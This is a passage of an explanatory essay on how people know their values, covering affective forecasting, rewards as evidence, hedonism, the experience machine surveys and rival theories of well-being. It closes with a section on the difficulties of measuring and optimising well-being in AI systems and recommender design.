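Craciun agrees that valuing involves emotional dispositions but denies that anyone needs a forecast to know about them. She first objects that Tooming and Miyazono generalize from one failure. Suppose you read ten o'clock on a station clock, and a passer-by tells you that most of the clocks there have stopped. You can no longer rely on your reading, even if your clock works, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody can learn the time from a clock. Similarly, Katherine may have noticed too few signs or judged them hastily, but that wouldn't show that present feelings are never enough.

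Katherine might also have valued having a child at the time and stopped later, in which case her disappointment reveals little about what she valued before. Tooming and Miyazono could drop this example and rely on their second step, since knowing about a disposition does seem to involve knowing what would happen. But Craciun thinks we know the disposition first and work out the future from it. This is plausible for ordinary dispositions. A cook who recognises sugar can know that it is soluble, and conclude that it would dissolve in her tea, without first predicting that it will dissolve.

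Another of Craciun's objections is less convincing. If Katherine knows that she values having a child, and that people who value this will be happy when it happens, she seems able to conclude that she will be happy, and therefore that no bus will kill her before the birth. That is far too much to learn by introspection. But valuing something is a disposition, and a disposition only concerns what would happen in suitable circumstances. Valuing a child implies only that Katherine would probably be glad of one if things went normally, not that they will.

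Her best objection is that any support for a forecast comes from the past and the present. To predict how they would feel on a rollercoaster, people draw on how they have felt on similar rides or on what their friends report. If they simply imagine the ride, their existing beliefs about the world shape what they imagine. Tooming and Miyazono hold that past experience is usually too limited to show what someone values. If so, a forecast based on that experience can't show it any better.

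This shows that a forecast contains no evidence from the future, which is true of every forecast, but it doesn't show that we learn nothing by forecasting. Someone asked how many windows her house has may need to imagine walking through it before she can answer, even though she already had the information. Imagining can also produce something new, the feeling she has while she imagines. In Craciun's own account, Katherine should picture herself with a newborn and notice whether she feels joy. Those are the first two steps of an affective forecast as Gilbert and Wilson describe it. The last step is to conclude that she will feel joy later. Katherine can skip it and conclude directly that she values having another child. But if she has pictured an unusually peaceful baby, she will be misled either way.

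Craciun thinks that having a correct theory of valuing is harder than predicting feelings. Katherine treats her envy of other mothers as a sign that she values having another child, but she wouldn't treat awe at dinosaurs that way. To tell the difference, she needs some idea, perhaps an unconscious one, of which feelings go with which values. Part of this theory has to be about Katherine herself, since envy might reflect a deep wish in one woman and a bad mood in another. Craciun argues that mistakes in such theories are a better explanation than bad forecasts for why people find their values hard to know.

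The end of Katherine's story supports Craciun. Disappointment after the birth might mean that Katherine didn't value having the child, but it might also come from exhaustion or postnatal depression. Even if she had forecast the disappointment perfectly, she wouldn't have known which. Still, a good theory isn't always enough. A young soldier may understand exactly what courage requires and have no idea how frightened he will be under fire. Tooming and Miyazono, who use this example, concede that a veteran can judge his own courage from experience. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that knowing one's values always requires forecasting. Craciun is therefore right that forecasting isn't necessary, but Tooming and Miyazono are right that people like the soldier have little else to rely on and can easily forecast wrongly.

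### Rewards as evidence

Most people learn a good deal about their values by trying things. In the blog post *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) suggest that human brains treat reward signals as evidence about values and revise beliefs about values much as they revise other beliefs. In their account, the rewards are not themselves the values.

According to Wentworth and Lorell, the values a person learns about are whatever consistent set of valuations gives the most compact description of her rewards. They compare values to a computer-generated object that exists only on a television screen. Viewers can discover a scratch on the object and predict that it will still be there later, because a single object gives the most compact description of all the pictures. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a person's rewards might not fit any such description, in which case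 there would be nothing for her to learn about.

One reader raised the case of rats that find salt unpleasant until they are short of it, and then find it rewarding. The rats' values seem to have changed, but both reactions also fit a constant preference for the right amount of salt. Under Wentworth and Lorell's account, either description could be right, depending on which is more compact.

The account also separates two things that may have happened to Katherine. If a second baby would have disappointed her at any time, she was wrong about her values. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this kind of mistake with someone who believes he values power even at other people's expense, then finds himself squeamish when the chance comes and realises that he always would have been. If pregnancy and birth changed what Katherine finds rewarding, her values changed. Wentworth and Lorell give pregnancy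 as an example of such a change.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether someone has discovered a value or acquired it. Another reader imagined being born among children with a strict work ethic, so that dutiful work came to feel good. Different parents, in this example, might have encouraged a love of puzzles instead. Because the good feeling in such a childhood is partly a cause of the value, it can't also be evidence that the child valued hard work all along.

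A harder test is a man who feels pleasure whenever he hurts people but rejects cruelty and avoids it. If reward is evidence of value, his pleasure suggests that he values other people's pain. Wentworth and Lorell answer that another cause of the pleasure can explain the evidence away. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that he values other people's pain and, independently, a 10 per cent chance that he has an inborn reflex that makes hurting people pleasant. Suppose also that either would always cause the pleasure and nothing else would. The chance of at least one cause is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, so once he feels the pleasure, the chance that he values other people's pain rises to 0.2/0.28, or about 71 per cent. If he then learns that he has the reflex, that chance falls back to 20 per cent, because the reflex would have caused the pleasure anyway.

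The calculation works because it assumes that a reflex and a value are different things, which is hard to maintain under Wentworth and Lorell's definition. If the man has enjoyed cruelty all his life, the most compact description of his rewards would seem to include a preference for it. They can set aside a drug rush as interference because, like a half-blue screen, it breaks the usual pattern, but the man's pleasure in cruelty is the usual pattern.

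They could add that the thought of being cruel distresses the man, and that this distress is also a reward signal. One reader observed that some drug users call their drug awesome while others feel hijacked by it, depending on whether they like the idea of themselves pursuing it. But on this view the man has two conflicting values, one of them cruel, which isn't what he means when he rejects cruelty. Seidman's account gives a clearer answer, which is that the man doesn't value other people's pain, however much he enjoys it, because he doesn't treat it as a reason to hurt them.

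A similar difficulty arises in a reader's example of someone who loses all reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. She would presumably use her beliefs about what she valued to restore the old rewards, so her values would seem to have survived the loss of those rewards. The reply compares this to rebuilding a damaged database from temporary copies. The database is still normally the authority, just as values normally "ground out in the reward stream". This is reasonable for ordinary life, but it doesn't explain what makes the restored rewards the right ones for her.

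### Values in the way people divide up choices

Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that rewards are only one of the places where values are found. Before a reinforcement-learning agent can evaluate its actions, it needs a state space, which divides possible situations and actions into manageable kinds. A woman planning tomorrow might ask whether to work or relax, or whether to stay at home or go out. She may spend the same day differently depending on which question she asks.

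In a simple robot, the state space merely reflects the rewards. Aronowitz imagines a designer who rewards a robot for escaping from hedge mazes and then chooses how it should represent them. Following Mark Ho and colleagues, the designer can score each representation by

value of a representation = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

If a detailed three-dimensional model allows a plan worth 92 points but using it deducts 40, it scores 52. A plain floor plan that allows a plan worth 90 and deducts 5 scores 85, so the designer should choose the floor plan. A robot built to trim the hedges would also need to represent their height. An observer could guess each robot's task from its representation, but the designer chose the reward first, and that choice explains everything the observer finds.

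People's state spaces have other sources. In a 2018 study by Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, a point at which French also tends to require a new verb. Aronowitz thinks a person's former values can also shape their state space. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes keeping meat and dairy apart matters, but she still plans lunch by asking herself which of the two to have. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly holds her old values.

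This conclusion is open to doubt. Someone can still think in pounds and ounces without valuing imperial measures, and Masha's question about lunch may be a similar habit. On the mixed accounts, she would value the old rule only if breaking it troubled her or she saw some reason to keep it. Aronowitz says she knows of no study that has tested whether past values persist in this way, and the experiment with French and German speakers was about videos rather than values.

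Another of her examples supports the more modest point that people can learn about their values only from feelings that the questions they ask could prompt. Hamza cares about birds and always chooses the option that he thinks will harm them least. When he buys windows, he compares single with double panes, although he knows that a visible coating protects birds far better. Aronowitz calls him ambivalent as well, but he may just have asked the wrong question. Either way, because he never considers coatings, he never pictures a bird flying into clear glass, and so he never has the feeling that would have reminded him what he cares about.

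### What a better prediction would add

Suppose a statistical model could predict Katherine's feelings after a second birth better than she can. It would help most in predicting how long those feelings would last, where her imagination is weakest and other mothers' reports over several years are most useful. She would still have to interpret the prediction, because a year of low mood might come from broken sleep and not from failing to value the child. Models of mood or life satisfaction predict how someone feels in general, whereas Tooming and Miyazono's conditions concern feelings about the thing she values. A model that predicts how often mothers feel glad about the child would give her better evidence.

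That evidence would still be incomplete if Seidman is right, because valuing the child also means treating the child's needs as reasons. A mother does this when she gets up at three every morning for her child, even if she feels no joy. A prediction that Katherine will be glad of the child in five years also wouldn't show that she values having one now, since the birth may change her values as well as her mood.

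The woman with the job offer has a similar problem. She feels a thrill when she imagines doing the new firm's work, which may mean that she values the work, or only that she would enjoy telling people about it. She can't use the commuting equation to find out which, however accurate it is about the drive. She might learn more by working with the firm on a small project and noticing whether a setback still bothers her when there is nobody to impress.

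## Are human values grounded in how experience feels?

Suppose the woman takes the job, and the firm's work matters to her as much as she hoped. According to the constitutive claim, feelings are what make things valuable, so the work is good for her only because of how it feels to do it. The best-developed version of this claim is hedonism about well-being, which holds that only pleasant experience is good for a person in itself, and only unpleasant experience is bad in itself. On this view, her salary, health and friends matter only because of the feelings they bring.

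### Bentham, Mill and the oyster

Bentham measured a pleasure mainly by how intense it is and how long it lasts. Its source made no difference, so an hour of pushpin, a children's game, could be worth as much as an hour of poetry. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill agreed that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends, but he thought some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that people who have experienced both kinds can tell which are better. Critics reply that if the game and the poem are equally pleasant but the poem is better, something other than pleasantness makes it better.

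Mill also argued that people desire only happiness for its own sake. If they come to love music or virtue for its own sake, he said, it has become part of their happiness. This account doesn't obviously fit the students who chose a career in which they expected to be less happy, unless "happiness" includes whatever they wanted.

The philosopher Roger Crisp, who defends hedonism, illustrates its central difficulty with a thought experiment. A soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, with 77 years of success and good company, or the life of an oyster, which feels like floating in a warm bath and can last as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains 1, the oyster's total exceeds Haydn's after 77,000 years, but most people would still choose Haydn's life.

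In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), Crisp argues that enjoyable experiences have feeling good in common, much as red and blue things have colour in common. They can still differ greatly, and someone who knew both lives might judge that no length of warm bath is as enjoyable as Haydn's life. This preserves Mill's conclusion without adding anything to pleasure, but it means that moments of pleasure don't simply add up over time, whereas they do in the integral that Kahneman and colleagues derived.

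### What introspection can show

Even if pleasure is good, hedonists need a reason to think that nothing else is. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu looks for that reason in how people form moral beliefs. He defends the view that pleasure is the only thing with moral value, which is broader than hedonism about well-being. His argument has three premises.

1. A process is as reliable as the beliefs it produces are likely to be true.
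2. Introspection, which is looking inward to see what an experience is like, reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs.

Sinhababu compares the second premise with noticing that sounds have volume, which anyone can do by attending to what hearing is like. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, he supports the third by pointing to widespread disagreement about morality. Suppose three equally large groups use the same process, such as consulting their consciences, and reach three incompatible conclusions. At most one group can be right, so the process leads people to the truth at most a third of the time. Sinhababu concludes that we should keep the belief that pleasure is good, along with whatever it implies about virtue and right action, and give up our other moral beliefs. He leaves open whether anything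 else is good, but argues that we have no reliable way of knowing.

Joe Carlsmith calls this kind of argument meta-ethical hedonism and thinks it is a bad one. Part of his objection is to people who believe that the goodness of pleasure is a separate, non-natural property. Introspection may acquaint them with the pleasure, but they still have to explain how they detect the extra property. Sinhababu could avoid this problem by treating goodness as a natural feature of the feeling. But then introspection shows only that pleasure feels good, which nobody denied, and leaves open whether everything worth having is a feeling.

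People also disagree about whether all pleasure has value. Someone who enjoys hurting others would find through introspection that his pleasure feels as good as anyone's, yet many people deny that it has any value. If disagreement discredits conscience, it is unclear why it shouldn't also cast some doubt on introspection.

*Contra hard moral anti-realism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to explain why people value things other than good feelings. It proposes that these values begin as rules of thumb that reliably make experience feel better in the long run. People need such rules because trying to maximise good feelings directly often fails. On this account, someone who finds that lying leaves them lonely might come to value honesty. The post suggests that if a person values something other than anyone's experience for its own sake, then probably either a process without feelings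 has altered her values at some point, or the thing is really a means to better experience.

This may be right about the origin of many values, but the post infers what values are now directly from how they began. A boy may start practising the piano because praise feels good, and at forty care about the music even when nobody is listening. The other explanation appeals to natural selection, which has no feelings and shaped people's enjoyment of sugar and warmth as well as their love for their children. If that history discredits their love as a guide to value, it also discredits their pleasures.

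### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974 and revised in 1989. He imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back. They would not remember plugging in, and everyone else could use a machine too, so nobody would need them to stay behind. In the 1989 version, they would plug in for life. Most people say they would refuse.

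1. If hedonism about well-being is true, a sufficiently pleasant life in the machine is better for a person than an ordinary life.
2. Most people who consider only their own good would refuse such a life.
3. The best explanation for their refusal is that something besides how experience feels, such as contact with reality, is good for a person.
4. Hedonism about well-being is therefore probably false.

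The word "probably" matters because most people could be wrong about what is good for them. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that an argument that went straight from what most people value to what is valuable would be invalid. Nozick's argument needs the third premise, and hedonists can attack it by finding other explanations for people's refusal to enter the machine.

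Some people refuse to enter the experience machine because they don't accept the terms of the story. In one survey, 34 per cent of those who rejected the machine gave reasons the story rules out, such as the risk that it would break down. Philosophers seem no better at following the instructions. In 2018, Guido Löhr found failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the non-philosophers who did. One philosopher wrote that he or she could not ignore "my husband and son", although the question was only about the chooser's own good.

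Other people who refuse to plug into the experience machine may be making a faulty affective forecast. They picture themselves floating in a tank, feel uneasy, and take the unease as a sign that life in the machine would be bad. But a person in the machine would never notice the tank. Nozick asks readers to disregard any distress about plugging in, but they may not be able to, just as people put off going to the dentist even when they know the discomfort is brief and worthwhile.

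### Reversing the choice

The most discussed explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a study of electricity customers. Some had a reliable, expensive service, and others had a cheaper one with more power cuts. When researchers offered them six combinations of price and reliability, about 60 per cent of each group preferred the one they already had, and only 6 per cent preferred the other group's. Nozick's readers might refuse the machine for the same reason, since they already have a life outside it.

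To test this, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine, and to say whether they wanted to leave. One group learned nothing about their real lives, a second learned that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent of the first group chose reality, compared with 13 per cent of the second and 50 per cent of the third.

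The Monaco result is the most revealing. Half the students chose to stay in the machine, though a hedonist should leave it for a millionaire's life if that life promises more pleasure, and someone who values reality has even more reason to leave. Something else must have kept them there. But Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, notes that each group had only 24 students, so the true share who would stay could easily be anywhere from about 31 to 69 per cent.

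De Brigard's cases also create the opposite bias, because the machine is now the familiar option. Weijers therefore wrote a case without a clear status quo for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014). A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently. Weijers asked first-year students which would be best for Boris, and other students about Nozick's original case.

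| Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Enter the machine, as in Nozick's case | 16% |
| Stay in it, real life not described | 46% |
| Stay in it, real life in prison | 87% |
| Stay in it, real life as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris, who has spent half his life in each | 55% |

Status quo bias accounts for only part of the increase from 16 to 55 per cent. Weijers also tested intermediate cases, and his 2018 figures show how much each change added. Rewriting the story to remove other distractions added 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a past in both worlds added another 12. If only the last change removed status quo bias, the bias accounts for less than a third of the increase. If choosing for a stranger also removed some of it, the share could be as high as 60 per cent. Even the last 12 points may not be entirely due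 to removing the bias, because the final version also said that Boris had enjoyed himself much more in the machine.

Relationships seem to matter at least as much. In the 2018 survey, 42 per cent of 140 Americans said accepting a place in a machine would be best for them. Another 101 people read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68 per cent of them accepted. De Brigard's students may have been thinking of relationships too, since they would lose everyone they knew by leaving. In a similar story by Weijers, a man visits reality, meets his father there and realises after a few conversations that this isn't the person he knows as Dad.

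This kind of attachment can be rational. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that it is sometimes rational to favour existing things of value just because they exist. For example, a mother who refused to exchange her son for a slightly more amusing boy would not be making a mistake. But if this explains the reversed cases, the explanation does not help hedonists, because a hedonist who considered only the mother's good would recommend the exchange.

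De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people already find meaning and fulfilment in virtual environments such as Second Life. This support is weaker than it appears because real people control the other characters in Second Life, unlike the companions in Nozick's machine.

The surveys show that Nozick's original case cannot refute hedonism by itself, but not that people are hedonists. Even for Boris, 45 per cent chose the much less enjoyable life, and Weijers concludes that this case gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

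### Two lives that feel the same

Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the people who chose the machine for Boris could have valued reality too, but valued pleasure more. Suppose contact with reality is worth 20 points, and Boris would get 60 points of pleasure in the machine and 30 outside it. Life in the machine would then be worth 60 points and life outside it 50. The same reasoning would explain why nearly everybody stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison.

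Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, to test whether people give reality any weight. Of 81 people, 73 said the real life would be best for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as badly flawed because the survey had no "equally good" option. But Rowland had asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Most of the others explained why reality mattered in itself.

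A subtler problem is that almost anybody should choose reality when it means giving up no pleasure. Suppose a hedonist is 95 per cent sure of her theory. Both lives contain 100 points of pleasure, and if she is wrong, contact with reality adds 20 points of value. The real life then has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 120 = 101, compared with 100 for the machine. She would choose reality for Boris even though she believes that contact with it is almost certainly worthless. This can explain her answer, but not why so many people gave the value of reality as their reason.

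Crisp makes a similar comparison between two lives. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and shows courage and love. In the other, she has exactly the same experiences in a machine. Hedonism implies that the lives are equally good for her, and Crisp accepts that this seems wrong. He suggests that we came to admire accomplishment because rewarding it benefited our ancestors' groups, and that we mistake its usefulness for value in itself. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer the explanation that only the real novelist does some good in the world, so people may notice that her life is morally better and conclude that it is better for *her*.

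A case by Shelly Kagan is harder to dismiss in this way. A businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one version he is right, and in the other they have all deceived him for their own gain. He does the same work in both, so his contribution to the world is much the same, yet the deceived man's life seems worse for him. A hedonist can answer that we are imagining how he would feel if he found out, though in the case as described he never does. This case and Rowland's survey are stronger evidence against hedonism than any refusal to enter the machine.

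### Well-being and everything else

People care about some things that are not meant to benefit them. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, recalls a futurist who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than research. Yudkowsky agreed that they might, but said he would never take them. He values making the discovery, not only the feeling of having made one. He would also object if people fell in love with simulated partners that had no minds, even if those people never found out.

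Yudkowsky accepts that happiness influences most of his decisions, but he says all value reduces to happiness only if happiness is the *only* consequence that counts. If he takes a painkiller before writing, he wants the pain to stop, but he also wants to finish the essay. He also sees no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures nobody will ever see. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it.

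A hedonist about well-being can accept nearly all of this. Well-being is what makes a life good for the person living it, and people can reasonably care about other things. A woman might spend her savings protecting a rare moss and be less happy for it. The hedonist says this made her own life go worse, but her choice may still have been admirable, and the moss's survival may be valuable without benefiting anyone. Yudkowsky's post is mainly about the future he wants to bring about, so it counts more directly against Sinhababu's broader view than against hedonism about well-being.

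The difference also affects how to interpret a 2021 survey by K. Inglis, who described a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces constant bliss and nothing else. Only 5.3 per cent of her respondents, at a Chinese university, thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. The rest might have thought that each person in it would be very well off but still regretted the loss of art, knowledge and everything else.

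### Desires, lists and engagement

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she actually gets what she wants, whether or not she believes she has. This explains what is wrong with the deceived businessman's life, since he wanted his family to love him and they didn't. It also explains why the machine would be bad for Yudkowsky. A less welcome implication is that life in the machine would be better for the minority who want to plug in.

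Hedonists object to desire theories that getting what you want can leave you no better off. Katherine, for example, wanted a second child, had one and was disappointed. Desire theorists usually answer that only informed desires count, meaning what she would want if she knew what life would be like with and without a second child. The hedonist can then say that only the feelings matter, since what Katherine needed to know was how each life would feel. But information about feelings doesn't have to settle what someone wants. The businessman could learn that a deceived life would feel exactly the same as an undeceived one and still want the undeceived life.

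Another objection to desire theories comes from Derek Parfit. In his example, you meet a stranger on a train, hear about her illness and hope that she recovers. Years later she does, but you never hear of it. Your desire has been fulfilled, but it is hard to believe that your life has gone better. Desire theorists can exclude desires that aren't about one's own life, but they then need to explain why a parent's wish for her children to prosper after her death is about her own life when the wish for a stranger's recovery isn't.

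According to objective-list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These usually include friendship, knowledge, achievement, health and pleasure. Hedonists object with the example of someone who has loyal friends, a Nobel Prize and perfect health but has never enjoyed any of it. If her life doesn't seem good for her, perhaps the things other than pleasure are on the list only because they usually bring pleasure. The list theorist can answer that the example shows only that enjoyment is very important. When pleasure is equal, as in Kagan's case, real friends still seem to make a difference.

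The joyless prizewinner is a more serious problem if she also cares nothing for the prize or her friends. In *Facts and Values* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that his good might fail to engage him. On Railton's view, something is good in itself for a person only if he would find it at least somewhat compelling or attractive if he were rational and aware. This engagement condition rules out some goods that list theories allow, such as a great achievement that wouldn't appeal to the achiever at all, however well he understood it. The condition leaves open whether everything that engages him is good for him.

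Hedonists see the view that nothing can benefit a person without appealing to him as an incomplete version of their own. They argue that the simplest explanation for this requirement is that the pleasure is the benefit. But pleasure could be necessary for a benefit without being the benefit, just as oxygen is necessary for a fire without being the fuel. A person can also be engaged by something without enjoying it. A man who nurses his dying father may find it the most compelling thing he has ever done and get no pleasure from it.

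List theorists object that a severely depressed woman may feel nothing when her daughter visits, yet the daughter's love still seems good for her. Railton can reply that her daughter's love would engage her if she were thinking clearly. But the more his condition relies on an improved version of the person, the less it protects her from an idea of her good that is alien to her. For example, an improved version of a man who likes football and beer might be engaged only by opera. Railton's fuller account tries to prevent this by asking what the better-informed self would want his *actual* self to want, which could well be football.

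Like Railton's, Yudkowsky's condition for full value requires both something real and someone who responds to it. No conclusive argument supports this middle position, but it accounts for both the deceived businessman and the joyless prizewinner, while each of the other theories has trouble with at least one of these cases.

### What a forecast should predict

These theories disagree about what the woman with the job offer needs to know.

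| Theory | What a forecast should predict | For the job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How pleasant or unpleasant each moment will be | Her mood on the road, at work and at home |
| Desire theory | Whether what she wants will come about | Whether the firm's work helps the people she wants to help |
| Objective list | How much of each good she will have | Time with friends, health, what she learns and achieves |
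| Engagement condition | Which goods she will have, and whether they would engage her | Whether the work is worthwhile and she would care about it |

The commuting equation predicts life satisfaction, which isn't quite what matters under any of the theories. A hedonist would want momentary affect, added up over the years. When people rate their lives, they may consider whether they have what they want, so the rating can reflect more than mood. But they can report only what they believe. The deceived businessman would have given his life a 9 because he didn't know he was being deceived.

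Judgments of how badly off the dialysis patients are can depend heavily on the choice of theory. Their average mood was almost as good as healthy people's. If the comparison is sound, a hedonist should conclude that the illness makes an ordinary day only slightly worse, though it may also shorten their lives. A list theorist would also count the loss of health, the hours on the machine and the journeys they can no longer make, which a mood rating reflects only if they make the patients unhappy. A desire theorist would ask whether the patients still want to travel. If they don't, and wouldn't after thinking it over, that theory may not count the loss either.

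Feelings remain useful evidence under every theory, since people tend to be lonely without friends and frustrated when they don't get what they want. If the engagement condition is right, and the woman could reliably forecast that the firm's work would still bore her after five years, however well she understood its importance, she would have good reason to doubt that doing it would be good for her. A forecast that she would love the work would not be enough to show that it would be good for her, because she would also need to know whether the firm does what it claims.

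## What happens when an AI system optimises a measure of well-being?

Someone considering a job offer can weigh their mood, their friendships and the firm's work without putting a number on any of them, but a company that wants its AI system to improve people's lives has to choose something it can record. Engineers then optimise that measure by repeatedly adjusting the system to raise the number. Whether people benefit depends on how closely the number follows their well-being, and on whether the system can raise it without making them better off.

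### From clicks to feelings

Recommender systems often optimise engagement, such as clicks and watch time, because it is easy to record. A video that makes people envious or angry can hold their attention and leave them feeling worse, so a site that maximises watch time may show them more videos like it. A model that predicted viewers' feelings could help the site avoid this. Mazeika and colleagues collected people's reactions to videos partly to offer an alternative to optimising engagement. But their models predicted reactions to single short clips, which is little evidence of how watching such clips for a year affects someone.

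In *Positive AI* (2024), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues argue for making well-being the aim of the whole service, so that Netflix, for instance, could change its autoplay feature or the targets its board reviews, as well as its recommendations. They think well-being suits this role because tested measures of it already exist and because it covers many of people's concerns about AI.

If a user becomes happier, it is hard to tell whether the app or something else in her life is responsible. Well-being also changes slowly, while companies update their algorithms quickly, so engineers will be tempted to use a faster measure, such as a mood rating at the end of each session.

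### Two lives, three measures

A company could measure well-being with ratings of life satisfaction or mood. Mood ratings suit a hedonist best if people record their mood as they feel it, not from memory. The company could also use a flourishing index, which combines scores for several areas of life. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's index covers six areas, and *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) adapts it for judging AI systems.

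These measures can disagree about who is better off. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for two people.

| | Ruth, a junior doctor | Tom, a part-time bookseller |
|---|---|---|
| **Average mood through the day** | 4 | 7 |
| **Life satisfaction** | 8 | 7 |
| Happiness and life satisfaction (average of the above) | 6 | 7 |
| Physical and mental health | 4 | 8 |
| Meaning and purpose | 9 | 5 |
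| Character | 8 | 7 |
| Relationships | 5 | 8 |
| Financial security | 7 | 4 |
| **Flourishing index (average of the six areas)** | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Tom scores higher on mood and Ruth on life satisfaction, but they score the same on the index. VanderWeele counts financial security only as a means to the other five areas. Without it, Tom leads by 7.0 to 6.4, but if meaning is counted twice instead, Ruth leads by 6.9 to 6.3. A careers assistant might encourage Ruth to leave medicine if it optimised mood, and to stay if it optimised life satisfaction.

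Ruan and colleagues want safeguards that stop a gain in one area from hiding a serious loss in another. Such a safeguard might draw attention to Ruth's health no matter how much meaning she finds in her work. Somebody still has to decide how low a score may fall and how much each area counts, and they think the public should have a say. They also state that their index is not ready to serve as a reward function, the score that an AI system learns to maximise.

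### Does everyone's 7 mean the same?

Averaging people's ratings relies on two assumptions about their "reporting functions", the term the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* uses for how people turn feelings into numbers. One is that the steps are even, so going from 4 to 5 is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 9. The other is that different people, and the same person at different times, use the numbers in the same way.

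Suppose a company compares two versions of an app by asking users to rate their well-being. With version A, every user answers 6. With version B, half answer 4 and half answer 9, so the average is 6.5 and version B seems better. That comparison treats every step on the scale as the same amount of feeling, but the same answers also fit a scale on which each step below 6 stands for twice as much feeling as each step above it. On that scale, half of version B's users have lost 2 × 2 = 4 units of feeling compared with version A and the other half have gained 3, an average loss of half a unit.

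Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show how general this problem is. They argue that, without strong assumptions, surveys that offer a few ordered answers can't establish which of two groups is happier on average. The ranking would hold if one group had a smaller share of people below every possible level of happiness, but they found that the data in nine prominent areas of happiness research did not meet the conditions for ranking groups. One example is Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. According to Bond and Lang, whether it made people happier depends on whether happiness has a normal distribution or a log-normal one, which has a long upper tail. Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments should look at indicators such as suicide, longevity and illness instead.

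The main evidence on the other side is that people's ratings of their feelings predict what they do later. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, analysed about 700,000 observations from Germany, Britain and Australia and found that people who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood later. Each step down the scale went with a roughly equal rise in the chance of leaving. They also found that a single rating predicted these actions better than a set of social and economic facts about the person.

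These results are hard to explain if the numbers are arbitrary. They are weaker evidence that the steps between the numbers are equal, because the chance of leaving may not rise evenly with unhappiness. They also don't show that a Finn's 7 means the same as an American's. Kaiser told Oxford Sparks that he doesn't know whether the pattern holds in poorer countries.

*A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how close the steps on a well-being scale are to evenly spaced, since small departures may make no practical difference. Whether they do depends on how the numbers are used. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) scores uneven spacing from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 and treats 0.2 as plausible. In an example with American data, spacing that uneven could put one estimate of compensation anywhere from about $186,000 to $312,000 a year. A company might therefore be fairly sure that poor sleep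 makes its users less satisfied, but much less sure how much money would make up for a given loss of sleep.

People also differ in how they answer. *A critique of the econometrics of happiness* (2018) uses Canadian data to examine why so many people choose 0, 5 or 10, and argues that people with different cognitive abilities use the scale differently. Assigning users at random to versions of an app would spread such differences evenly between the groups, but it would not correct for uneven steps on the scale or for one version changing how people use it.

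### Choosing the highest score

Even a measure with no systematic bias will disappoint someone who picks whatever scores highest. Suppose that

measured score = well-being + error

and a company tests 100 versions of its app. The versions' true effects on well-being follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true effects. The variances add up to 2, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points.

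The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version will therefore seem to be about 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5 points better than average. But that score is the sum of two quantities with identical distributions, and nothing distinguishes one from the other. On average, each must contribute half. The real improvement is therefore about 1.8 points, and the other 1.8 is luck. When the variances differ, the general rule is

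expected real gain = measured gain × variance of well-being / (variance of well-being + variance of error)

If the error had three times the variance of well-being, only a quarter of the measured gain would be real.

The company should still choose the winner. A gain of 1.8 points is much better than nothing, though a perfect measure would have found a version worth 2.5. Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the company can correct its expectations without changing its choice. But noisier scores are more likely to be extreme, so the order can change if some versions have noisier scores than others, for example because fewer people tried them.

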